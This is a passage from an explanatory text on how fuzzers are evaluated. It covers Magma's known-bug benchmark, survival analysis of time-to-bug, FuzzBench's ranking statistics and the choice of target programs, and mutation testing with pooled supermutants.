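Hazimeh and colleagues tested seven fuzzers: AFL, AFLFast, AFL++, FairFuzz, MOpt, Honggfuzz and SymCC-AFL. Each ran ten 24-hour trials and ten seven-day trials on every program, with the same seeds and the same limits on time and memory. The experiment took 200,000 processor hours.

"Magma: A Ground-Truth Fuzzing Benchmark" set Magma to stop the program whenever an input triggered a bug, so that the fuzzer would save the input. It then ran the saved inputs on a copy of the program built with AddressSanitizer to see which bugs the sanitizer could detect. The numbers of bugs reached and triggered therefore measure the fuzzers' performance, while the number detected mostly measures the sanitizer's.

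In the 24-hour trials, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. MOpt triggered 37 of these at least once in its ten trials, Honggfuzz 33, and the other five fuzzers between 21 and 24 each. According to the paper's text, Honggfuzz triggered 11 bugs that no other fuzzer did, but the paper's table of 24-hour results shows only four such bugs for Honggfuzz and six for MOpt.

Honggfuzz and MOpt found significantly more bugs per trial than all the other fuzzers on three of the seven programs, according to Mann-Whitney tests run separately for each program. Honggfuzz also did best on libpng, and AFL++ did best on libtiff. FairFuzz did significantly worse on libxml2, OpenSSL and PHP. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL mostly did not differ significantly from each other.

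With only ten trials each, that last result is weak evidence that the four fuzzers are equally good. Even if all the fuzzers were equal, about seven of the paper's 147 pairwise tests would be significant at its threshold of 0.05, so an isolated significant result could be due to chance. The leads of Honggfuzz and MOpt are unlikely to be due to chance, since each appears against several opponents and on several programs.

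Honggfuzz's lead is also hard to attribute to a better strategy. Honggfuzz ran inputs at least three times as fast as the AFL-based fuzzers, which Hazimeh and colleagues link to its support for persistent mode. It also replaces memory-comparison functions with versions that report partial matches. That probably explains why it triggered one libpng bug in under a minute, while most of the AFL-based fuzzers did not trigger it in 24 hours.

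The longer trials exposed seven bugs that no fuzzer had triggered within 24 hours. MOpt triggered all seven, Honggfuzz one, and the other five fuzzers none. Someone who stopped after a day would have underestimated MOpt's lead over most of the other fuzzers.

### When a trial never finds the bug

With known bugs, an experimenter can also measure how long a fuzzer takes to trigger each one, but many trials end before the fuzzer triggers the bug. Suppose a fuzzer gets ten 24-hour trials and triggers a bug in four of them, after 2, 5, 9 and 20 hours. A machine failure ends another trial after 6 hours, and the remaining five run for the full 24 hours without triggering the bug. Statisticians call the last six results censored, because the time to trigger the bug is known only to exceed 6 hours in one trial and 24 hours in the other five.

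Averaging only the four successful trials gives 9 hours, which is far too optimistic. By that measure, a fuzzer that triggered the bug after 12 hours in every trial would look worse than one that usually fails to trigger it.

Hazimeh and colleagues use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here the bug "survives" as long as the fuzzer hasn't triggered it. The Kaplan-Meier estimator calculates the probability that the bug survives beyond time *t* as

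*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all times up to *t* at which some trial triggered the bug,

where *n* is the number of trials still running without the bug just before that time, and *d* is the number that trigger it then.

| Hour | Trials still running without the bug | Probability that the bug survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69 |
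| 20 | 6 | 0.69 × 5/6 = 0.57 |

The failed machine's trial counts in the first two rows and then drops out, so the experimenter uses its six hours of data without guessing what would have happened next. The bug has an estimated 57% chance of surviving a 24-hour trial. Because the curve never falls to 0.5, the median time to the bug is longer than 24 hours, but the experimenter can't tell from these data how much longer.

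Plotting separate curves for reaching and triggering a bug shows where a fuzzer gets stuck. Hazimeh and colleagues did this for a libtiff bug that fuzzers can reach through two programs, a general tool for copying images and a small program written for fuzzing. The fuzzers reached the bug quickly through both, but all of them triggered it faster through the small program.

In the Magma paper's tables of average times, a failed trial counts as lasting until the time limit. The averages therefore depend on the limit and are too low whenever some trials fail. For MAE115, MOpt's average was 22.6 hours in the 24-hour trials and 61.5 hours in the seven-day ones. Significance tests are less affected, because the Mann-Whitney test can treat failed trials as tied for last place if all trials have the same time limit.

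In its standard report for Magma results, HexHive also estimates an expected time for bugs that only some trials triggered. It assumes that the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of triggering the bug in the next hour is always the same. The usual estimate under this assumption is the total time run divided by the number of successes, or 162/4 = 40.5 hours in the example. But a fuzzer builds on its earlier finds, so its chance often rises during a trial, as when it works its way from "good" to "bad!". An estimate beyond the time limit depends entirely on the assumption of a constant chance.

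Other suites have adopted similar methods. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a framework for testing fuzzers on device firmware, counts the bugs triggered over ten 24-hour trials and plots how long bugs survive before a fuzzer finds them.

### How a suite decays

Old bugs stop fitting into software as it changes. Magma grew to nine projects and 138 bugs in 2021, then stayed the same for several years. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that when the developers moved the projects to recent versions in 2025, they could no longer apply 57 of the bugs. The developers repaired most of these and dropped 11, which left 127 bugs in version 1.3.

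They then ran three fuzzers on the new version for 24 hours. Together the fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. In the original experiment, the order of the top two was reversed, with Honggfuzz triggering 33 bugs and AFL++ 23. The fuzzers, programs and bugs have all changed since then, and the paper gives neither the number of trials nor a significance test. The results show that fuzzers can still trigger many of the bugs, but are weak evidence for ranking the fuzzers.

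Elahi and Wang examined the limits of forward-porting in a 2024 paper. Riom, Houy and colleagues measured those limits independently in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks* (2025). They took 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities for which they had found a public input that triggers the original bug, restored the faulty code in newer versions of the software, and tried the input again.

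Restoring the old code was enough to bring back 24 of the 32 bugs in versions close to those Magma first used, but only 17 in the latest versions. Nine more also required undoing later changes to the program. The researchers gave up on the remaining six, which would have required undoing too many changes. About half of the changes that got in the way were new or improved input checks, which block the faulty case before it reaches the old bug. About a fifth altered a variable's name, type or structure.

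The work took over a year, much longer than HexHive's 1.8 hours per bug would suggest. Magma's developers can work faster because they add bugs without first proving that an input can trigger them. Riom and colleagues required a working input for each bug. When an input failed, they had to find out why, and identifying a single code change that blocked it could take a week.

Their test may be too strict, since a different input may still trigger a bug that the old input no longer triggers. It may also be too lenient, because bugs with a public triggering input are probably easier to restore than others. The thesis *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs* reports much less success with three open-source libraries, where one of 22 vulnerabilities could still be triggered and two could be reached.

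Restored bugs can also interfere with each other or with the program. Riom and colleagues found two bugs in the programming language Lua that can't exist in the same version. Restoring one of them made the program fail most of its own tests. A fuzzer that finds a bug in such a program is no longer being tested on realistic software. The researchers propose revising the suite every year and dropping bugs that have become too hard to maintain.

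### How far to trust the counts

Nobody knows whether every bug in Magma can be triggered. Only 54 of the original 118 came with an input that triggers the bug. The 43 bugs triggered in 24 hours are 36% of the whole suite but 80% of those 54, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the fuzzers did badly. Bugs that can't be triggered don't distort a comparison between fuzzers, since every fuzzer misses them, but they leave fewer bugs to compare the fuzzers on.

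Fewer bugs can therefore distinguish between fuzzers than the suite contains. Magma averages 17 bugs per program, far more than the earlier suites with real bugs, but libpng has only seven, and in 24 hours the fuzzers triggered only about six per program. With such low counts, many trials tie. This is consistent with Madadi and colleagues' finding that the ranking of fuzzers by bugs on one Magma program hardly predicts the ranking on another. It is better to compare fuzzers by their totals across all programs than by their results on any one program.

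Known bugs may also favor the tools that first found them. Fuzzers found some of Magma's bugs, and its developers used fuzzers to prove that others could be triggered. They concede that this may bias the suite toward bugs that fuzzers can find, but reply that anyone who triggers another bug adds to the proven ones. That reply is only partly convincing, because most of the new proofs will also come from fuzzers. A tool that finds a different kind of bug gets no credit until someone adds such bugs to the suite. Testing on current software has the opposite bias, because developers have already fixed the bugs that established fuzzers found, so those fuzzers have less left to find than a new one does.

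Finally, developers can tune a fuzzer to a public suite, deliberately or by keeping whatever changes raise its score. Hazimeh and colleagues expected to prevent this by regularly adding new bugs to Magma, which takes little work per bug. But Magma did not change from 2021 to 2025, while dozens of papers used it. Magma's developers found 246 vulnerabilities in its projects that were published after the 2021 version. These could provide a fresh test, because a fuzzer tuned to the old bugs could not have been tuned to them.

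## FuzzBench and the choice of target programs

Magma supplies programs with known bugs, but researchers still have to make every fuzzer work with every program and pay for the computing time. *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a sound comparison of ten fuzzers on 20 programs takes about 11 processor years and could cost more than $2,000 on Google's cloud. Some researchers told the team that an evaluation had taken several months of work. Google released the FuzzBench service in March 2020 to take over most of this work and expense. Researchers submit a fuzzer, and Google runs the experiment on its own machines for free.

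### From submission to report

1. The researcher writes about 100 lines of code that tell FuzzBench how to build and start the fuzzer, and submits them with a list of the fuzzers and programs to compare.
2. Google's maintainers review the code, while an automatic test checks that the fuzzer works with every program.
3. FuzzBench builds each program once for every fuzzer, plus a separate copy for measuring coverage.
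4. Each trial runs on its own virtual machine with one processor core and 3.75 GB of memory. By default, every pairing of fuzzer and program gets 20 trials of 23 hours.
5. Every 15 minutes, FuzzBench saves the inputs that the fuzzer has kept and runs them on the separate copy.
6. FuzzBench publishes a report and the raw data.

The limit is 23 hours because Google rents out spare machines at a fifth of the normal price, but only for up to 24 hours at a time.

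The 22 default programs come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. They range in size from zlib, a compression library with 875 edges, to bloaty, with 89,530. All fuzzers start from the same seeds on a given program, but PHP has 2,782 seed files and six programs have none.

For each program, the report plots coverage over time and gives A12 and a Mann-Whitney test for every pair of fuzzers. It also shows which code only one fuzzer reached. In Metzman and colleagues' main experiment, with 11 fuzzers, such code made up 0.16% of all the code regions covered.

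FuzzBench runs AFL and its relatives with an option that skips AFL's deterministic stage, a systematic series of simple mutations that can take days. MOpt did significantly better than AFL when AFL ran this stage, but no better when AFL skipped it. This may be one reason MOpt was among the two best fuzzers in the original Magma experiment but only seventh of 11 on FuzzBench. Metzman and colleagues also mention differences in versions and in how AFL++ was configured.

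FuzzBench standardizes fuzzing experiments and mainly measures coverage. By 2021 it could also count bugs, but its default programs, unlike Magma's, have no list of known bugs to serve as ground truth. Metzman and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that even Magma has only 7 to 22 bugs per program, compared with thousands of places where a bug could be.

Google later added programs chosen for their bugs. For the competition described in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Liu, Metzman et al., 2023), it selected 15 program versions, each with one known bug originally reported by OSS-Fuzz. With a single bug per program, nobody has to work out which crashes come from the same bug, although an undiscovered second bug would go unnoticed. *FIXREVERTER* contributed a suite of ten programs with nearly 8,000 artificial bugs, made by undoing code that looks like a bug fix. Five fuzzers found 219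 of these bugs.

It is unclear whether Google still runs the free service in 2026. FuzzBench's documentation page *Running an experiment* directs most users to the service and explains that maintainers may start experiments by hand. FuzzBench's *2024-10-21-2028-libafl report* (2024) covers one fuzzer and notes that the experiment was incomplete. According to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, Google had last changed the project's code in February 2025 and had not archived the project as of March 2025. The code is public, so researchers can also run FuzzBench at their own expense.

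### From many programs to one ranking

A FuzzBench report ranks the fuzzers across all programs by average normalized score and by average rank. The average normalized score is a fuzzer's median coverage on each program, as a percentage of the highest median any fuzzer reached on that program, averaged over the programs. The average rank is the fuzzer's rank by median coverage on each program, averaged over the programs.

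The two methods can rank different fuzzers first. In this invented example, each cell shows the median number of branches covered, then the score and the rank.

| Program | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B | Fuzzer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 (100, 1st) | 980 (98, 2nd) | 900 (90, 3rd) |
| 2 | 5,000 (100, 1st) | 4,850 (97, 2nd) | 4,600 (92, 3rd) |
| 3 | 2,000 (100, 1st) | 1,980 (99, 2nd) | 1,700 (85, 3rd) |
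| 4 | 4,000 (50, 3rd) | 8,000 (100, 1st) | 7,200 (90, 2nd) |
| Average score | 87.5 | 98.5 | 89.25 |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |

Fuzzer A has the best average rank and the worst average score. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so A's narrow wins on three programs outweigh its failure on the fourth. Someone about to fuzz a single unfamiliar program would probably prefer B, which is never far behind.

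The two rankings also conflict in real experiments. AFL++ had the best average rank in the main experiment (3.68, against 4.45 for Honggfuzz), while Honggfuzz had the best average score (97.76, against 96.53). In FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024), which covers an unfinished experiment, AFL++ led by rank and LibAFL by score. At the 2023 competition, LibAFL_libFuzzer had the highest coverage on 23 of 38 programs but almost none on three others, including one where it crashed right after starting. Metzman and colleagues found both rankings useful and could not say which is better, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

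FuzzBench also tests whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. It starts with the Friedman test. For *k* fuzzers with average ranks *R* on *n* programs, the test statistic is

χ² = 12*n* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × (Σ*R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4).

In the example this is 4 × (12.875 − 12) = 3.5. If the fuzzers were equally good, all six possible orders would be equally likely on each program, and 27% of experiments would give a value at least this high. The example therefore gives no evidence that the fuzzers differ.

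After a significant Friedman result, the Nemenyi test identifies which fuzzers differ. It requires their average ranks to be at least a critical difference apart:

CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*n*)).

The value of *q* depends on the number of fuzzers, and for three fuzzers at the 5% level it is 2.34. This makes the critical difference in the example 1.66, which is more than the difference of 1.25 between the average ranks of A and C. FuzzBench shows the result in a critical-difference diagram, which places the fuzzers along a line by average rank and joins those that don't differ significantly with a thick bar. In the example, a single bar would join A, B and C.

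With 11 fuzzers and 22 programs, the critical difference is a little over three ranks. In the main experiment, AFL++ significantly outperformed the bottom four fuzzers but not the other six.

The *n* in these formulas is the number of programs. Increasing the number of trials from 20 to 200 would make each median more precise but leave the critical difference unchanged. Halving that difference would take four times as many programs.

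### These programs or programs in general

"AFL++ covers more code than AFL on these 22 programs" is a narrower claim than "AFL++ covers more code than AFL", and the two need different analyses. For the narrow claim, the programs are fixed and the results vary by chance only from trial to trial. The experimenter can compare the trials on each program separately and correct for the number of tests. For the general claim, the programs are themselves a sample, and AFL might have come out ahead on another sample. Each program therefore counts as one observation, however many trials are run on it.

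Suppose one fuzzer's true advantage over another varies between programs with a standard deviation of *s*, and the difference between single trials on the same program varies around that advantage with a standard deviation of *t*. With *P* programs and *T* trials of each fuzzer per program, the average advantage has a standard error of

√(*s*²/*P* + *t*²/(*PT*)).

For a claim about these programs only, the first term drops out. The table shows the standard errors if *s* and *t* are both 10 percentage points.

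| Design | Error for these programs | Error for programs in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 programs, 20 trials | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 programs, 40 trials | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 programs, 20 trials | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 programs, 5 trials | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Doubling the trials on five programs barely reduces the error in the general claim, whereas spreading the original 100 trials over 20 programs nearly halves it. However, five trials per program are too few to say much about any single program.

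If a test considers only which fuzzer did better on each program, it needs at least six programs to support the general claim at the 5% level. With five, there is a 6% chance (2/32) that one of two equally good fuzzers does better on every program.

These calculations assume that the experimenter drew the programs at random. Metzman and colleagues instead picked widely used and varied programs from the roughly 400 projects then in OSS-Fuzz. Whether their ranking applies to other software, such as programs nobody has prepared for fuzzing, is a matter of judgment.

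Two repetitions of the main experiment used the same 22 programs. AFL++ had the best average rank every time, but in one repetition the order on average score changed, with AFL++ narrowly overtaking Honggfuzz. Twenty trials are therefore enough to reproduce most of the ranking on those programs, but the repetitions could not show whether the ranking would hold on others.

Paaßen and colleagues tested how the choice of programs affects the ranking of fuzzers. They drew random sets from their 42 programs, 1,000 for each size they tried from 5 to 35, and ranked their eight fuzzers on each set. On all 42 programs, AFL without its deterministic stage came first. On some sets of 15, AFL built with a different compiler ranked above it, and on some, FairFuzz came second to last. Even with 35 programs, FairFuzz beat AFL++ on some sets, although AFL++ was ahead on the full 42.

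These examples are extremes among 1,000 draws, so they show what can happen but not how often. But the method understates the problem in one respect, because any two sets of 35 programs drawn from 42 share at least 28, so their rankings will resemble each other more than rankings from two entirely separate sets would.

### Program and seed properties that change the ranking

To find out why rankings change, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, ran AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Entropic (an improved libFuzzer) on 11 FuzzBench programs. Each fuzzer had 24 trials of 24 hours on each program. Each trial used a new random selection of seeds, which was the same for all four fuzzers. The researchers then used regression to estimate how a fuzzer's rank from 1 to 4 depends on the fuzzer, the program's size, and the seeds' coverage, file size and running time.

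Their model includes interactions, which allow a property to affect some fuzzers more than others. Let *X* be the number of places by which a program is larger than the median one when the programs are sorted by size. With seed properties at their lowest levels, a larger program changes libFuzzer's rank by 0.12*X*. Using AFL++ instead gives a change of −1.1 + 0.12*X* − 0.22*X* relative to libFuzzer on the median program, where a negative number is an improvement. AFL++ is therefore ahead of libFuzzer by

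1.1 + 0.22*X* ranks.

AFL++'s lead is 1.1 ranks on the median program, 2.2 on the largest of the 11 (*X* = 5) and zero on the smallest (*X* = −5). A comparison on small programs could therefore show the two fuzzers tied, while one on large programs would show AFL++ far ahead. Wolff and colleagues also estimate that switching from libFuzzer to AFL affects the rank about as much as staying with libFuzzer and moving to a program five places higher in the size ranking.

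Seed properties had smaller effects in the model, but the source of the seeds could reverse a ranking. On lcms, a color-management library, AFL++ came first and libFuzzer last when the seeds came from earlier libFuzzer runs. With seeds generated by AFL, Entropic came first, libFuzzer second and AFL last. The probability that a random AFL trial beat a random libFuzzer trial fell from 85% with libFuzzer's seeds to below 1% with AFL's. This is probably because a fuzzer's old inputs already cover what it finds easily, so they help other fuzzers more.

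The estimate for program size rests on only 11 programs, and large programs may differ from small ones in other ways that affect the results. The analysis also treats trials as independent, though all trials on one program share its size, so the confidence intervals for the size effect are probably too narrow. The model fit much better when Wolff and colleagues let every effect differ between programs, so the formula describes an average and is a poor guide to any one program. For example, seeds with higher coverage helped AFL++ against Entropic on libjpeg-turbo but hurt it on libpcap.

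### Near-identical fuzzers and saturated programs

The 2023 competition took place at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing. Google ran eight entries and four established fuzzers on FuzzBench. Most entrants had extended AFL or AFL++, and several of the resulting tools performed almost identically.

Liu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two fuzzers' scores on all the programs are exactly proportional. The similarity between the entries AFLRustRust and AFL+++ was above 0.99. Cosine similarity tends to be high here because scores are never negative and good fuzzers score highly on most programs. For example, a fuzzer that scored 100 on every program and one that alternated between 100 and 50 would have a similarity of 0.95. A value above 0.99 still indicates a close match, and libFuzzer's similarity to AFL+++ was only about 0.93.

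Near-copies of a fuzzer can distort average ranks. Suppose we add to the four-program example a copy of fuzzer A that always covers slightly less code than A. Fuzzer B drops from second to third on three programs, so its average rank worsens from 1.75 to 2.5, while A's stays at 1.5. A's lead over B grows from a quarter of a rank to a full rank, although neither fuzzer has changed. B's average score stays the same.

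Some programs are now saturated, meaning that fuzzers perform almost equally well on them. On libjpeg, every fuzzer in the competition scored within 2% of the best, and on firestore almost all the fuzzers covered the same number of lines. By contrast, scores ranged from 19 to 95 on lcms and from 49 to 98 on openthread. A saturated program hardly affects the average score, but a difference of a few lines on it counts as much toward the average rank as a twofold difference on another program.

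Well-developed seeds can also cause saturation. When Metzman and colleagues started 11 fuzzers from seed files that OSS-Fuzz had collected over many processor years, the worst fuzzer averaged 97% of the best one's coverage, compared with 86% in the main experiment. OSS-Fuzz had produced those files with AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz, which put those four fuzzers at a disadvantage.

Dropping saturated programs makes an experiment more sensitive, but dropping them after seeing the results exaggerates how much the choice of fuzzer matters. People also fuzz programs on which all fuzzers do equally well, so a claim about programs in general has to include them.

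Only seven of the 15 programs with a known bug were particularly useful for telling the fuzzers apart. AFLRustRust and Pastis, another entry, found the most bugs, with eight each, while AFL++ and libFuzzer found six each. A difference of two bugs is too small to rank them. The scoring also used the median of 20 trials, so a fuzzer that found a bug in 11 trials got the same credit as one that found it in all 20.

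### Development and test programs

Developers use FuzzBench to improve their fuzzers as well as to compare them. According to Wolff and colleagues, AFL++ went through more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years. Some improvements found this way are clearly real. For example, a poor result on SQLite led libFuzzer's developers to a programming error in one of their mutation operators. But developers can also tune a fuzzer to FuzzBench's programs, just as they can to Magma's bugs.

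Metzman and colleagues argue that FuzzBench's programs are so numerous and varied that a fuzzer tuned to them would probably do well on programs in general. That is plausible if the tuning produces a broad feature, such as better handling of comparisons, but less plausible if it produces a gain of 1% or 2% after dozens of attempts.

Machine-learning researchers deal with the same problem by tuning on one set of data and testing on another. Liu and colleagues did this with programs in their fuzzing competition, giving entrants 29 public programs to work with and keeping another 24 hidden until the final evaluation. Entrants normally need a program's code to make their fuzzer work with it, but FuzzBench keeps the fuzzer's code separate from the program's, so a fuzzer that works on the public programs should also run on the hidden ones.

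The final evaluation used both sets, so tuning could still improve a fuzzer's results on more than half of the programs. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the hidden programs, which would have shown how much of a fuzzer's performance carried over to programs it wasn't tuned on. Hidden programs can be used for tuning once they are published, so each competition needs new ones.

Researchers working alone can set some programs aside at random before development starts and test on them only once, after the last change to the fuzzer. Splitting the programs leaves fewer for tuning and fewer for the final test, so both are less precise. But if a new technique gains 8% on the development programs and 2% on the test programs, 2% is the better estimate of how much it will gain on similar software.

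## Mutation testing as a measure of fuzzers

Known bugs are in short supply. Magma has about 17 per program, and people had to restore each of them by hand. Software testers have an older method that produces as many faults as they like. In mutation testing, an experimenter makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus instead of a plus or a different constant, and runs the tests on every copy. Each changed copy is a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program. (Fuzzers also mutate, but they change inputs, whereas here the experimenter changes the program.)

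### A ten-line example

This C function calculates the average of *n* whole numbers and returns 0 for an empty list.

```c
int average(const int *values, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    if (n <= 0) {
        return 0;
    }
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        sum += values[i];
    }
    return sum / n;    /* drops any remainder */
}
```

Suppose one test checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3, and another checks that the average of an empty list is 0. Together they execute every line.

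| Change | Effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `n <= 0` becomes `n < 0` | With an empty list, the program divides by zero and crashes. | killed |
| `sum = 0` becomes `sum = 1` | 2 and 4 now add up to 7, but 7 / 2 without the remainder is still 3. | executed but unnoticed |
| `i < n` becomes `i != n` | *i* counts up from 0 in steps of one, so the loop still stops at *n*. | equivalent |

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. The mutation score therefore leaves it out:

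mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 1 / (3 − 1) = 50%.

Coverage is 100% here, but the score shows a gap in the tests. A third test, with the single number 3 as input, would make the second mutant return 4 and raise the score to 100%. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so researchers often divide by all mutants instead, which makes the score somewhat too low.

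### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch small artificial faults also catch real ones, which are often more complicated.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) tested the coupling effect on 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, it compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the fault. If the coupling effect holds, that test should kill mutants that the other tests leave alive, and it did for 73% of the faults.

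Part of this success comes from coverage, because a test that executes new code usually kills some mutants there. When the added test did not increase coverage, it killed more mutants in only 59% of cases, and about two on average.

Just and colleagues then examined the 95 faults without a matching mutant. Better or additional kinds of change could have imitated 32 of them. They saw no suitable small change for the other 63, usually because the developers had needed to rework an algorithm. One of these faults was a check for whether *u* × *v* equals zero, which can be true in computer arithmetic even if neither number is zero.

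They also compared automatically generated test suites that caught a fault with suites that missed it, counting only mutants that both suites executed. The suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of 194 faults.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this experiment had not controlled for the number of tests. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more faults simply because it is larger. They used about 300 real faults in nine C and Java programs. The correlation between mutation score and catching the fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suites varied in size, but fell to between 0.05 and 0.20 when suites were the same size. They attribute the weak correlation to irrelevant mutants. Most faults had at least one mutant detected by largely the same tests,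 but only about 1% of all mutants were even moderately similar to the fault by this measure.

For about two thirds of the faults, suites in the top tenth by mutation score still caught the fault significantly more often than random suites of the same size. The average gain was 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults.

The low correlations are less damaging than they look, because each concerns whether a suite catches one particular fault, which is a very noisy outcome. There is also no reason to hold the number of inputs constant when two fuzzers get equal time, since running more inputs per hour is a real advantage. But if the score mostly reflects how many inputs a fuzzer ran and how much code they reached, measures that need less computation would suffice. Neither study tested fuzzers, so neither shows directly that a fuzzer that kills more mutants finds more real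 bugs.

### Pooling mutants

Mutation testing takes far more computing time with fuzzers than with ordinary software tests, because a fuzzing trial takes 24 hours and a typical test takes a fraction of a second. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) generated 141,278 mutants for seven fuzzing targets. Running one fuzzer for a single trial on each mutant would take 387 processor years, and thirty trials on each would take more than 11,000.

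The most effective shortcut in ordinary mutation testing is to run each test only on the mutants whose changed code it executes. This requires a fixed set of tests, whereas a fuzzer may generate different inputs because the code has changed. Görz and colleagues therefore worked out a different procedure:

1. Fuzz the original program in 13 trials of 48 hours. Keep the inputs from the trial that executed the median number of mutated places.
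2. Combine mutations into "supermutants", programs that each contain several of them.
3. Run the kept inputs on the supermutants and record which mutations they kill.
4. Fuzz the surviving mutations for one hour per supermutant, starting from the kept inputs.
5. Rerun every crashing input on clean copies of the original and the mutant. Count a kill only if the original exits without an error signal and the mutant's exit code is different.

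The last step stops a fuzzer from raising its score by reporting crashes that never happened or by breaking the program when it inserts its own instructions.

Mutations in the same supermutant must not interfere with each other. Suppose an image viewer has mutation A in its code for PNG files, B in its code for GIF files, and C in code that runs for every file. No kept input executes both A and B, so they can share a supermutant, and a crash on a GIF file must come from B. C has to stay separate, because every input that executes A or B also executes C.

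Görz and colleagues took the mutations that no kept input had executed and randomly grouped them into supermutants of a hundred. If a crashing input later executed several mutations in one supermutant, they split that supermutant, reran the input on the parts, and resumed fuzzing the parts that survived.

Pooling cut the number of programs to fuzz from 141,278 to 37,146. The number fell by a factor of 20 for libevent, a networking library, but only by 1.8 for guetzli, a JPEG encoder. A likely reason is that the kept inputs executed under 3% of libevent's mutations, so nearly all the unexecuted ones could go into large groups. Guetzli's inputs executed more than half of its mutations.

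One mutation can still mask another, for example by diverting the program before it reaches the other fault. As a check, Görz and colleagues fuzzed each of 690 surviving mutants separately for 24 hours with every fuzzer. The fuzzers killed only three, so neither masking nor the one-hour limit seems to have prevented many kills.

Even with these savings, testing four fuzzers took 16.4 processor years. That is about ten times as much per fuzzer and program as FuzzBench's estimate for a sound comparison (11 years for ten fuzzers on 20 programs). Step 4 took most of that time, although the inputs from step 1 alone produced 97.5% of the kills that the four fuzzers achieved between them. Skipping step 4 would save a lot of time but would be unfair to a fuzzer that looks for suspicious code and directs its inputs there, which none of these four does.

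Görz and colleagues also suggest testing a random sample of mutants. A sample of 10,000 would estimate a kill rate of 9% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

### What four fuzzers killed

The experiment compared AFL, AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer on curl, guetzli, libevent, re2 (regular expressions), woff2 (fonts), and two programs for fuzzing c-ares, a library for internet name lookups. Görz and colleagues chose targets that had not crashed in 48 hours of fuzzing, so that crashes would come from the mutations.

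They used 31 kinds of change. Some were the usual ones, such as altering a comparison, and others were typical causes of security flaws, such as faulty memory allocation or a missing lock.

| Fuzzer | Mutants executed | Mutants killed | Killed with AddressSanitizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% | 7.9% |

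AFL++ killed only 91 more mutants than Honggfuzz, which is too few to rank them. On each program, a fuzzer's score depends heavily on one selected trial, and AFL's trials on guetzli executed from 2,500 to 12,000 mutations. Honggfuzz was ahead by 146 kills before step 4. In the final results, AFL++ killed more mutants on five of the seven targets, but two equally good fuzzers would split seven targets at least that unevenly 45% of the time. A claim about programs in general still rests on seven targets, however many mutants were tested. The evidence that libFuzzer did worst is stronger, because it killed the fewest mutants on every target.

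Görz and colleagues learned little about these fuzzers from the mutation score that they could not have learned from coverage. On the six targets other than re2, taken together, the four fuzzers rank in the same order by mutants executed as by mutants killed. With re2 included, AFL executed the fewest mutants but killed more than libFuzzer. This difference is entirely due to re2, where AFL crashed on most mutants because of bugs in its own instrumentation.

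### Failing to trigger a fault and failing to notice it

AFL++ never executed 69% of the mutants and executed another 22% without killing them. Görz and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses behind such numbers. As with Magma's bugs, a fuzzer may fail to trigger a fault, or it may trigger the fault without detecting it. Better inputs help with the first problem, and better checks for failure help with the second.

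Many mutants were probably unreachable for any fuzzer. The two c-ares targets contain the same 4,822 mutations, but the fuzzers executed at most 88 of them through the target that creates queries and at most 941 through the one that reads replies. Each target calls only some of the library's functions, so the low percentages in the table depend as much on the targets as on the fuzzers.

Görz and colleagues examined by hand a random sample of 100 mutants that had survived the 24-hour check, to find out why. Eleven were equivalent to the original program, and five might have led to a crash. The other 84 changed what the program does but were unlikely to crash it.

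Equivalent mutants are therefore a minor problem here. If 11% of the mutants that AFL++ executed but didn't kill were equivalent, excluding them would raise its kill rate among executed mutants from 28% to 31%. Equivalent mutants also count against every fuzzer equally, so they don't affect comparisons between fuzzers.

Silent faults are a much bigger problem. In the ten-line example, a fuzzer could easily kill the mutant that divides by zero, but not the one that starts the sum at 1, because it doesn't know what the average should be. Manual examination shows that most surviving mutants can behave differently from the original, but not whether the fuzzers had generated inputs that expose the difference. Görz and colleagues suggest running the same inputs on the original and the mutant and comparing their behavior, which would distinguish failing to generate such an input from failing to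 detect the wrong behavior. A developer looking for unknown bugs has no correct version to compare with, so this works better for evaluating fuzzers than for fuzzing.

Sanitizers make some silent faults visible. In the example, AddressSanitizer would catch a mutant whose loop runs while `i <= n`, because the loop reads past the end of the array.

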